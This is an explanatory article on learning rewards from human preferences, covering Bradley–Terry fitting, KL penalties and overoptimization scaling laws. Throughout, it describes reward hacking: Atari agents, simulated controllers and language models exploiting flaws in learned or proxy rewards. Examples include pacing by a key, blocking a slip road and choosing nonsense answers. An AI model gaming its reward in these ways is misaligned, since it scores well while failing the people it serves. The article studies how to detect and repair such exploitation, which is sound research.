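# How agents exploit rewards learned from preferences, and how the training trajectories limit their skills

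## How a reward is learned from preferences and used to train an agent

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a way to train a robot or computer program when nobody can write a formula for what it should do. People watch pairs of short clips of its behaviour and choose the better one in each pair. A neural network learns to give scores that agree with those choices, and the robot or program then trains to earn high scores. The same method is now widely used on language models, where people compare written answers instead of clips.

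When a robot arm cleans a table, its *state* at each moment consists of the angles of its joints, the position of the sponge and the crumbs that remain. In each state, the arm takes an *action*, such as turning a joint by a few degrees. The rule that picks the action is the arm's *policy*, usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *segment* is a short clip of it. A *reward* is a number attached to each state and action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward along a trajectory.

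Choosing the reward is difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table as an example of a task for which it is unclear how to build a reward. An engineer could reward the robot arm for every crumb that disappears from the camera's view, but then the arm would earn as much by laying a cloth over the crumbs as by wiping them up. The *true reward* is the one that captures what the person wants, and here nobody can write it out. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but it is hard to steer a machine with many joints and a very inhuman shape. Preference learning only requires the person to recognise a clean table, which almost anyone can do.

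The arm also has to come across good behaviour before training can reinforce it. *Exploration* is the part of training in which the arm tries actions that its current policy does not favour. An untrained arm moves at random, so it visits few kinds of states and its clips are hard to judge. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a preference-learning algorithm, therefore starts with a phase without labels, during which the agent earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Other methods use such a phase for *skill discovery*, which trains a set of distinct skills by rewarding diversity, without a task reward. A *skill* is a policy conditioned on a code z, so that each value of z produces a different behaviour. For example, one value might make the arm wipe in circles and another make it push crumbs towards the edge.

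### The training loop

Most later work follows the loop that Christiano and colleagues set out. For the table-cleaning arm it runs like this:

1. The arm acts under its current policy, at first a random one, and a computer stores the trajectories.
2. The computer cuts segments out of them and shows a person two at a time. In the 2017 version each clip lasts one to two seconds.
3. The person picks the better segment, calls the two equal, or declares them impossible to compare. The record of this choice is a *preference label*. A tie counts as half a vote for each side, and the computer discards pairs that the person could not compare.
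4. A neural network fits a function to all the labels so far. This function is the *learned reward*, or *reward model*, and it gives a score to any state and action.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward. The changed policy produces new trajectories, and the loop returns to its first step.

In experiments, a program often labels the pairs instead of a person. The researcher picks a reward function, hides it from the agent, and has the program label each pair according to it. The researcher then evaluates the agent using the hidden function as the true reward.

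Returning to the first step matters because the agent's behaviour changes during training. Labels from the first hour describe a flailing arm. A week later the arm holds a sponge and moves purposefully, which none of the early clips show. The labelled trajectories are the *reference trajectories*, and their *coverage* is the share of the agent's possible behaviour that they represent. Each new round of labels extends coverage to the policy's recent behaviour. If the labelling stops, the policy can keep changing while the reward stays the same.

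People only have time to compare some of the pairs, so it also matters which ones they are shown. Christiano and colleagues fit several reward models, called a *reward ensemble*, to resampled versions of the same labels, and ask people to compare the pairs on which the models disagree most. They call this a crude approximation to asking the question whose answer would improve the agent most.

### From labels to scores

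The fitting step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two segments and r̂ for the learned reward, and add up r̂ over the steps of each segment. The predicted probability that the person prefers σ¹ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right)}$$

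Suppose that the rewards in one segment sum to 3 and those in the other to 1. Exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, for a total of 22.8. Dividing 20.1 by 22.8 gives 0.88, so the model predicts that the person picks the higher-scoring segment 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

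Training looks for the r̂ that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} \Big(m\log p + (1-m)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment of the pair. The label m is 1 if they chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ for a tie. In the example, a label that agrees with the prediction gives a loss of −log 0.88, or 0.13. A label that disagrees gives a loss of 2.13 and a large gradient that narrows the gap between the two sums.

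People sometimes choose the worse clip by mistake, even when the other is plainly better. The formula above gives such mistakes almost no probability when the gap in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Without the cap, one mistake on an easy pair could badly distort the fit.

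The network never receives a score for a single step. If the arm lifts the sponge, wipes, and knocks over a cup within one clip, the label covers all three actions. The network has to infer from many overlapping comparisons which of them the person cared about.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length. If both have 20 steps, each gains 20c, so the difference between their sums stays the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that the constant matters whenever an episode (one run of the task) can end early.

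Suppose a robot arm gets −1 for every step until the table is clean and the episode ends. Finishing in 10 steps gives −10 and finishing in 50 gives −50, so the best policy is to finish quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these totals to +10 and +50, so the best policy is never to finish. Both reward functions fit equally well with any set of comparisons between trajectory segments of the same length, so more labels of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

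A bad choice of constant can also go unnoticed. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that illustrates this. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that happens to give every state a negative reward will do well on the −1 task without having learned it.

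If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every trajectory's total reward, and the problem disappears. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes, but they did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals something about the task that the agent was supposed to learn from the labels. Knox and colleagues suspect that the constant is partly why researchers often fix episode lengths. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests another remedy, which is to extend each episode past its end with steps that have zero reward. Segments can then include those steps, and comparing them with ordinary segments fixes the constant.

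*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the most complete account of these ambiguities. It assumes unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people could compare segments of any length, including empty ones, their choices would determine the constant, because comparing a single step with an empty segment shows whether that step is worth more or less than zero. Comparisons between whole trajectories leave more of the reward undetermined, but some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, suppose we add 5 to the reward when the arm picks up the sponge and subtract 5 when it puts it down. If later rewards aren't discounted, these changes cancel over any run that begins and ends with the sponge on the table, and the best policy stays the same.

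The labeller's inconsistency helps in learning the reward. If people always chose the segment with the higher sum, the labels would show only the order of the sums. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that gives either some positive amount or −10 with equal chance. Perfectly consistent labels rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whatever the size of the win, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Under Bradley–Terry, how often people choose one segment over another depends on the difference between their sums, so the size of that difference can be inferred from the labels.

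The loss contains no term for states that no labelled segment visits. Skalse and colleagues' favourable results assume that people compare every possible segment repeatedly, whereas a real project labels a few hundred or a few thousand pairs. The network still scores the unlabelled states, using the weights it fitted on labelled ones. Sometimes this works well. For example, a reward learned from crumbs on the left half of the table may carry over to the right half. But McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe the reward away from the labelled trajectories as largely unconstrained by the data, and point out that neural networks can give spuriously high scores there.

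### The KL penalty

One common precaution is to keep the policy near behaviour on which the reward model is likely to be right. It is standard for language models, where the starting policy already writes fluent text and the reward model scores a whole answer at once. Write π₀ for the starting policy, π for the policy in training, and y for an answer to a given prompt. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far π has moved:

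$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence of π from the starting policy π₀ is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely produce. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so the coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

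Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model from drifting too far from the text on which the reward model is accurate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, mainly emphasize variety. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or answers if several tie, even if the reward is perfect.

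With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy that maximises the penalised objective, π\*, gives each answer a probability equal to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that π\* is optimal. For any policy π, the penalised objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique maximum.

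The formula makes it easy to see what the penalty can and cannot do. Suppose that a model can give three answers to a prompt, and that the reward model badly overrates one of them, which is nonsense. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Starting probability | Learned reward | Optimum at β = 4 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 1 | 0.871 | 0.397 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 0.123 | 0.119 |
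| Nonsense | 0.001 | 8 | 0.006 | 0.484 |

At β = 4, the nonsense stays rare and the good answer becomes slightly more likely, but at β = 1 the nonsense takes nearly half the probability. The penalty doesn't depend on where the reward model is wrong, so it holds back every change in proportion, including good ones. A large enough error in the reward can still make a bad answer likely, unless that answer's starting probability is exactly zero, in which case it stays zero.

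Adding a constant to all three rewards would not change the table, because it multiplies every entry by the same factor, which the division by Z removes. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The problem with early endings therefore does not arise when people compare whole answers to the same prompt. However, the formula describes an ideal that a real training run only approximates, and the run may stop well short of it or reach a different policy.

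### Three separate faults

Suppose the table-cleaning arm ends up waving a sponge in the air. There are at least three places to look for the cause.

The problem may be in the labels. The person labelling may have been careless, the robot's arm may have hidden the crumbs in the clip, or the hired labellers may want something different from the robot's future owners. Korbak and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which labellers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. With that much disagreement, it is not obvious that a single true reward underlies the labels. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly will also reproduce their flaws.

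A reward model can also learn the wrong reward from correct labels, which is called *reward misidentification* if the model still predicts new labels well. For example, if the sponge moves quickly in every clip that people preferred, a reward for moving the sponge quickly may fit the labels as well as a reward for removing the crumbs. The Bradley–Terry formula can cause this kind of error because it assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it contains no damage. Most people would probably prefer the second, so a model that assumes their choice reflects summed reward will learn something false from a correct label. Knox and colleagues instead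 propose modelling the choice by how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

The remaining possibility is that the agent has found an error in the reward model that did no harm until training led the agent to it. This is *reward exploitation*, behaviour that scores high on the learned reward but low on the true reward, and agents trained on Atari games have shown it. For example, the reward model might be accurate for every state in the reference trajectories but assign far too much reward when the arm holds a sponge up against the camera, a position it never took while people were labelling. The policy doesn't need to understand the error to exploit it, because it tries many behaviours during training and those that score well become more frequent.

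Each fault needs a different repair. Clearer instructions or longer clips may fix bad labels, but they won't fix a reward model that confuses speed with cleaning. That requires clips in which a fast agent cleans badly or a slow one cleans well. Exploitation requires a limit on how far the policy moves, or new labels on the states it has reached. Some faults are also easier to detect than others. The usual test is to hold back some of the labels and see whether the reward model predicts them. The held-back labels contain the same mistakes as the rest and come from the same trajectories, so a high score alone doesn't rule out any of the three faults or guarantee a good policy.

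## Atari games: agents exploit a frozen reward, and new labels repair it

Atari games are convenient for studying learned rewards because each game's score can serve as the hidden true reward. Two studies from 2017 and 2018 used this setup to test what happens when training continues after the labels stop.

### Pong with early labels only

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Normally they collected 500 labels on clips of an untrained agent and about 5,000 more while the agent practised. In one variant they collected all the labels, about 5,000, at the start. These agents performed poorly. They had almost as many labels, supplied by the same program, but the labels covered different behaviour.

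In Pong, a player wins a point by hitting the ball past the other paddle. With labels only from early in training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the same volley repeated endlessly. An untrained agent misses most balls, so its clips probably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward fitted to such clips can penalise misses accurately but give nothing for winning a point. The agent then has no reason to do more than keep the ball in play, which leaves the score at zero. Agents that received labels throughout training won by about 20 points.

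### A finished reward and a new agent

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a reward that had already worked. They dropped Space Invaders from the seven games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because exploration is difficult in them. Their agents began by imitating a few games played by an expert tester. Without these demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because their clips showed no behavior worth preferring. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play.

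For each game, Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Having a fully trained reward from the first step should have made the task easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents had scored about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 with continuing labels. The published curves, from one run per game, show the learned reward rising during training while the game score falls sharply.

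The usual checks had given little sign of the exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game score on play by the successful agents. When a program supplied the labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge, especially when added up over 1,000 steps. They agreed less closely over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation to this, because an agent can take advantage of a reward that comes at slightly the wrong time.

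Suppose a game gives 100 points for picking up a key, and the reward model spreads those points over the ten steps the character takes to reach it. If the character always takes the key, the predicted rewards and the game score add up to the same total over a long stretch of play. But a new agent could step back and forth in front of the key, repeatedly collecting the reward for approaching it without scoring any points.

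The experiment both freezes the reward and trains a new agent on it, so it doesn't show whether the original agent would also have gone wrong if the labels had stopped. The Pong variant, however, involved only one agent, which did go wrong when the labels stopped. McKinney and colleagues later studied how new agents learn from a frozen reward, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

Freezing a reward doesn't always do harm, as the other six games show. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a related test on simulated control tasks, using a reward model frozen after an initial training phase. In the worst run, the predicted return rose far above anything the agent could have earned, while its true performance collapsed. Only one run went this badly, so the effect on the average was small and not statistically significant.

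### How new comparisons close a loophole

A reward model can predict the correct reward on every training trajectory for the wrong reason. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives a clear example, in which an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal square. The researchers trained a network to predict this true reward directly, rather than learning it from preferences, using trajectories from an expert agent.

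The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. On the expert's trajectories, this matches a reward for reaching the goal, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When Michaud and colleagues deleted the goal from the picture, the output was still close to 1. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 even when the agent stood on one of the two.

Whether such an error matters depends on what the agent can do. In a version of the grid with two goals, agents did about as well with the faulty reward as with the true one. Michaud and colleagues point out that these agents would fail badly if the grid also contained an object that deleted the goals, because the faulty reward would send them straight to it. Clips of the original grid could not have revealed this failure.

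Michaud and colleagues also examined reward models for Atari games, again fitted to the true reward. In Seaquest, the model relied most on the part of the screen that displays the score. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had both covered the score, so their reward models couldn't use it. If they hadn't, their results would have shown little about tasks that don't display a score.

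When labelling continues during training, the agent's exploitation produces the clips needed to correct it. Suppose the agent in the key example has started pacing, and pacing fills half of its recent play. The computer draws clips at random from that play, so half of the new pairs compare pacing with something else. The reward model may give the pacing clip a 95% chance of winning, the highest its formula allows. If the labeller picks the other clip, the loss for that pair is 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a label that agrees. The next round of fitting therefore lowers the reward for pacing. Even a tie helps, because it trains the model to give the two clips equal scores.

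New labels take time to correct an exploit. If pacing fills only 2% of play, about 4% of the pairs compare a clip with pacing to one without it, so the behaviour may spread before many labels penalise it. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score fall temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when they added mistakes to the labels, but they found lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards. Their schedule also reduces the labelling rate to about an eleventh of its initial value by 50 million steps, which saves effort but leaves fewer new labels to correct exploits that appear late.

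### When the labels are the problem

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the labelling program with human contractors in some runs. These runs also had labels throughout training, but some agents still learned the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

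In Pong, agents improved with more labels from the contractors. But more labels won't reliably fix this kind of error, because they express the same preferences. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but the resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless movements. Labelling mistakes were a smaller problem. Contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which made little difference in most games but substantially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

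### Repairing a reward that someone wrote by hand

Engineers often have a rough idea of the reward they want, and starting from nothing wastes it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward, called a proxy, and use preferences to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

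1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy to produce a set of trajectories from each.
3. Ask the labeller to compare every trajectory in one set with every trajectory in the other.
4. Fit a correction g to all the labels so far, and add it to the proxy to get the next reward.

The comparisons mostly cover behaviour that the current reward encourages. If the policy has found a loophole in that reward, the exploit appears in its trajectories, which can be compared with ordinary behaviour from the reference policy.

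A label alone doesn't determine how to correct the reward. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent chooses among four outcomes, and the reference policy always picks B.

| Outcome | Proxy | True reward | Lower A | Raise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The proxy leads the agent to A, and the labeller prefers B. Lowering A and raising B both fit that label. If the correction lowers A, the agent moves on to D, which is the best outcome. If it raises B, the agent merely copies the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fit g with a loss that favours lowering:

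$$\text{loss}(g)=L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g)+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

Here g(τ) is the correction summed over a trajectory τ. The first term is the usual preference loss. The second applies to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly and discourages changing either trajectory's reward. The third applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and discourages changing the preferred trajectory's reward, so the label is easiest to fit by lowering the other trajectory's reward. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the correction can still raise the proxy later where it is too low.

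The method can stop before it finds the best outcome. If C were truly the best outcome in the table, the agent would still move from A to D. The labeller would prefer D to B, the proxy would also rank D above B, and the agent would never try C. The paper describes a variant that sometimes compares other policies to avoid this, and proves a bound on the variant's total regret, but the main experiments use the simpler version.

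Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with proxies that are known to produce bad behaviour:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent does | Pairs per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | 1,521 |
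| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

One baseline kept the proxy and penalised the agent for moving away from the reference policy. Two others learned a reward from scratch, one using the method of Christiano and colleagues, and another two corrected the proxy with the ordinary preference loss. Over nine random seeds, the repair method significantly beat every preference-learning baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic. After the first round of labels, none of these baselines significantly beat it on any task. It also outperformed the reference policy on every task.

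The tomato task shows why the alternatives struggled. After 1,800 labels, the reward learned from scratch rewarded the agent each time it entered a square with a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The agent therefore stayed at one tomato. One method for correcting the proxy compared the agent's trajectories only with one another. These trajectories all led to the sprinkler, so the method learned to reward the tomatoes along the way but not the others.

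The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Performance barely changed when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised one, which suggests that the contrast it provides matters more than its skill. But the proxy reward has to contain some information, since the method never got close to the best performance in the tomato task when they started from a random reward.

All the labels came from a program that had access to the true reward, which probably makes every method in the comparison look better than it is. In the tomato task, performance fell when the program labeled 75% of pairs correctly instead of 90%.

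### Retraining on the repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents on them with different random seeds, the same test the Atari rewards had failed. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, the new agents came close to the best achievable performance.

The training procedure may explain some of this. In the Atari loop, a single agent developed alongside the reward, so the labels covered only the behavior it happened to show as it learned. In the repair method, each round trains a new policy from scratch on a fixed reward, then collects labels on that policy's behavior. A loophole that a new agent could easily find therefore has several chances to appear before the reward is final.

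The new agents then trained for longer than any agent had during the repair. Their performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Nobody had labelled the behaviour that appears after that much training, so the repair could not have corrected it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how much anyone should optimise the repaired reward.

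### What continued labelling costs

In Atari, the labels were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, their full schedule takes about nine hours and covers less than 1% of the agent's play. Spreading the labels over training adds little labelling time, since the total stays about the same, but people have to be available throughout. The contractors in the 2018 study labelled a new batch about every six hours. Continued labelling prevented collapse in three of nine games, which seems well worth the time and money.

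Repairing a reward with new labels is harder in other tasks. Judging a course of insulin treatment requires an expert and takes far longer than judging two seconds of Pong, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated their labels because real ones would have cost too much. The agent also has to behave badly before anyone can label the behaviour, which is harmless in a game or a simulator but could harm a real patient.

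New labels may also fail to change the reward model enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports experiments with language models on counselling and creative writing. The researchers identified the habits that their models had picked up by exploiting the reward and retrained the reward model on them, but the exploitation continued. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Separate penalties for the habits worked better than retraining when the researchers kept updating them during training, but they too could only target habits that had already appeared in the model's answers. Continued labelling may therefore not work as well with language models as it did in Atari.

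## Language models: how reward-model quality sets the peak of true performance

The Atari experiments show that a frozen reward can ruin an agent, but not how far training can safely go first or how much a better reward model would help. Answering those questions requires measuring the true reward at many points in training and repeating the run with many reward models, which would take too many human labels to be affordable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people.

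### A large reward model in place of people

This "gold" reward model has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its scores count as the true reward. As in the Atari experiments, a program labels pairs by the true reward, here always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 labels this way and set 10,000 aside for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000, and varied the number of labels in further runs. They then froze each reward model, optimised a language model against it, and recorded the gold score throughout.

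The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and only the one with the highest learned reward is kept. The model doesn't change, but the set of answers it yields does. The KL divergence of these selected answers from ordinary ones is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights step by step and usually produces a much larger KL divergence.

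One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a reward model of 12 million parameters picked the correct answer, "A sponge". With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the learned reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55.

The gold model therefore rates a pothole above a sponge, and most people probably wouldn't. The experiment measures how well a small reward model replaces a large one, but not the large model's own errors about what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the experiment's main limitation. With real labellers, those errors would add to the ones described below.

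### Two curves

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores 0 and scaled so that gold scores have a variance of 1. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

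$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model, and each method has its own pair. A large α means early optimisation raises true performance a lot, and a large β means further optimisation soon helps less and then lowers it.

Gao and colleagues found both curve shapes by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy, though the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

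The second formula is worth checking when it comes from a secondary source. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) prints the reinforcement-learning curve with a term in KL where the original has √KL · log √KL, which gives it the best-of-n shape. Past the peak, a best-of-n curve falls back to zero at twice the peak distance, while the reinforcement-learning curve does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) prints the formula correctly.

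Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments. Random noise in the learned reward would not produce a peak if the noise and the true reward both followed normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scored 2 points above average would then have, on average, a true reward 1 point above average, so the true reward would keep rising with the learned reward, but half as fast.

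### Where the peak lies

The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)$$

Since log d\* equals α/β − 1, the bracket in the formula for R reduces to β at the peak, and the peak's height is βd\*. The following table applies this result to two hypothetical reward models, both with α = 1.

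| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward, β = 0.3 | True reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 2.5 | **1.8** (peak) |
| 10.3 | 106 | **3.1** (peak) | 0.7 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

With the worse reward model, true performance peaks lower and sooner. Raising β by a third cuts the peak from 3.1 to 1.8, and the policy reaches it at a fifth of the KL divergence. Even stopping training at the best point does not close this gap. At d = 2 the two models' results differ by only about 0.1, so a short trial run could easily miss how much they differ later.

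For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the original gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The table shows this pattern, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak of true performance for a reward model of a given size.

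More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on the test pairs. Training on new labels helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 labels reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different labels reduced it to 0.655.

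The size of the language model had little effect on over-optimization when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although a stronger policy could in principle find the reward model's errors faster. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between learned and true reward. The comparison covers only two sizes, both very small by today's standards.

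Surprisingly, the KL penalty didn't improve true reward at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty can keep a policy from passing the point where true reward peaks but can't make that peak higher.

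KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the true reward nor the learned one. Best-of-n sampling would need more than 10⁴⁶ samples per prompt to reach a KL of 106. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

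### How much more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the peak itself. They start from an idealised model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

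$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. Even with perfect knowledge of those answers, the policy can only choose the best one, and the best of m normal draws grows no faster than √(2 log m). Similarly, a KL divergence of K allows roughly a choice among e^K answers. The smaller of these two limits applies, so increasing K helps only up to a point that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels.

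The prediction fits well even though the independence assumption is clearly false for real text, where a label on one answer is informative about similar ones. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the peak on new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the results for the larger reward models distinguished it from √log M. The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels.

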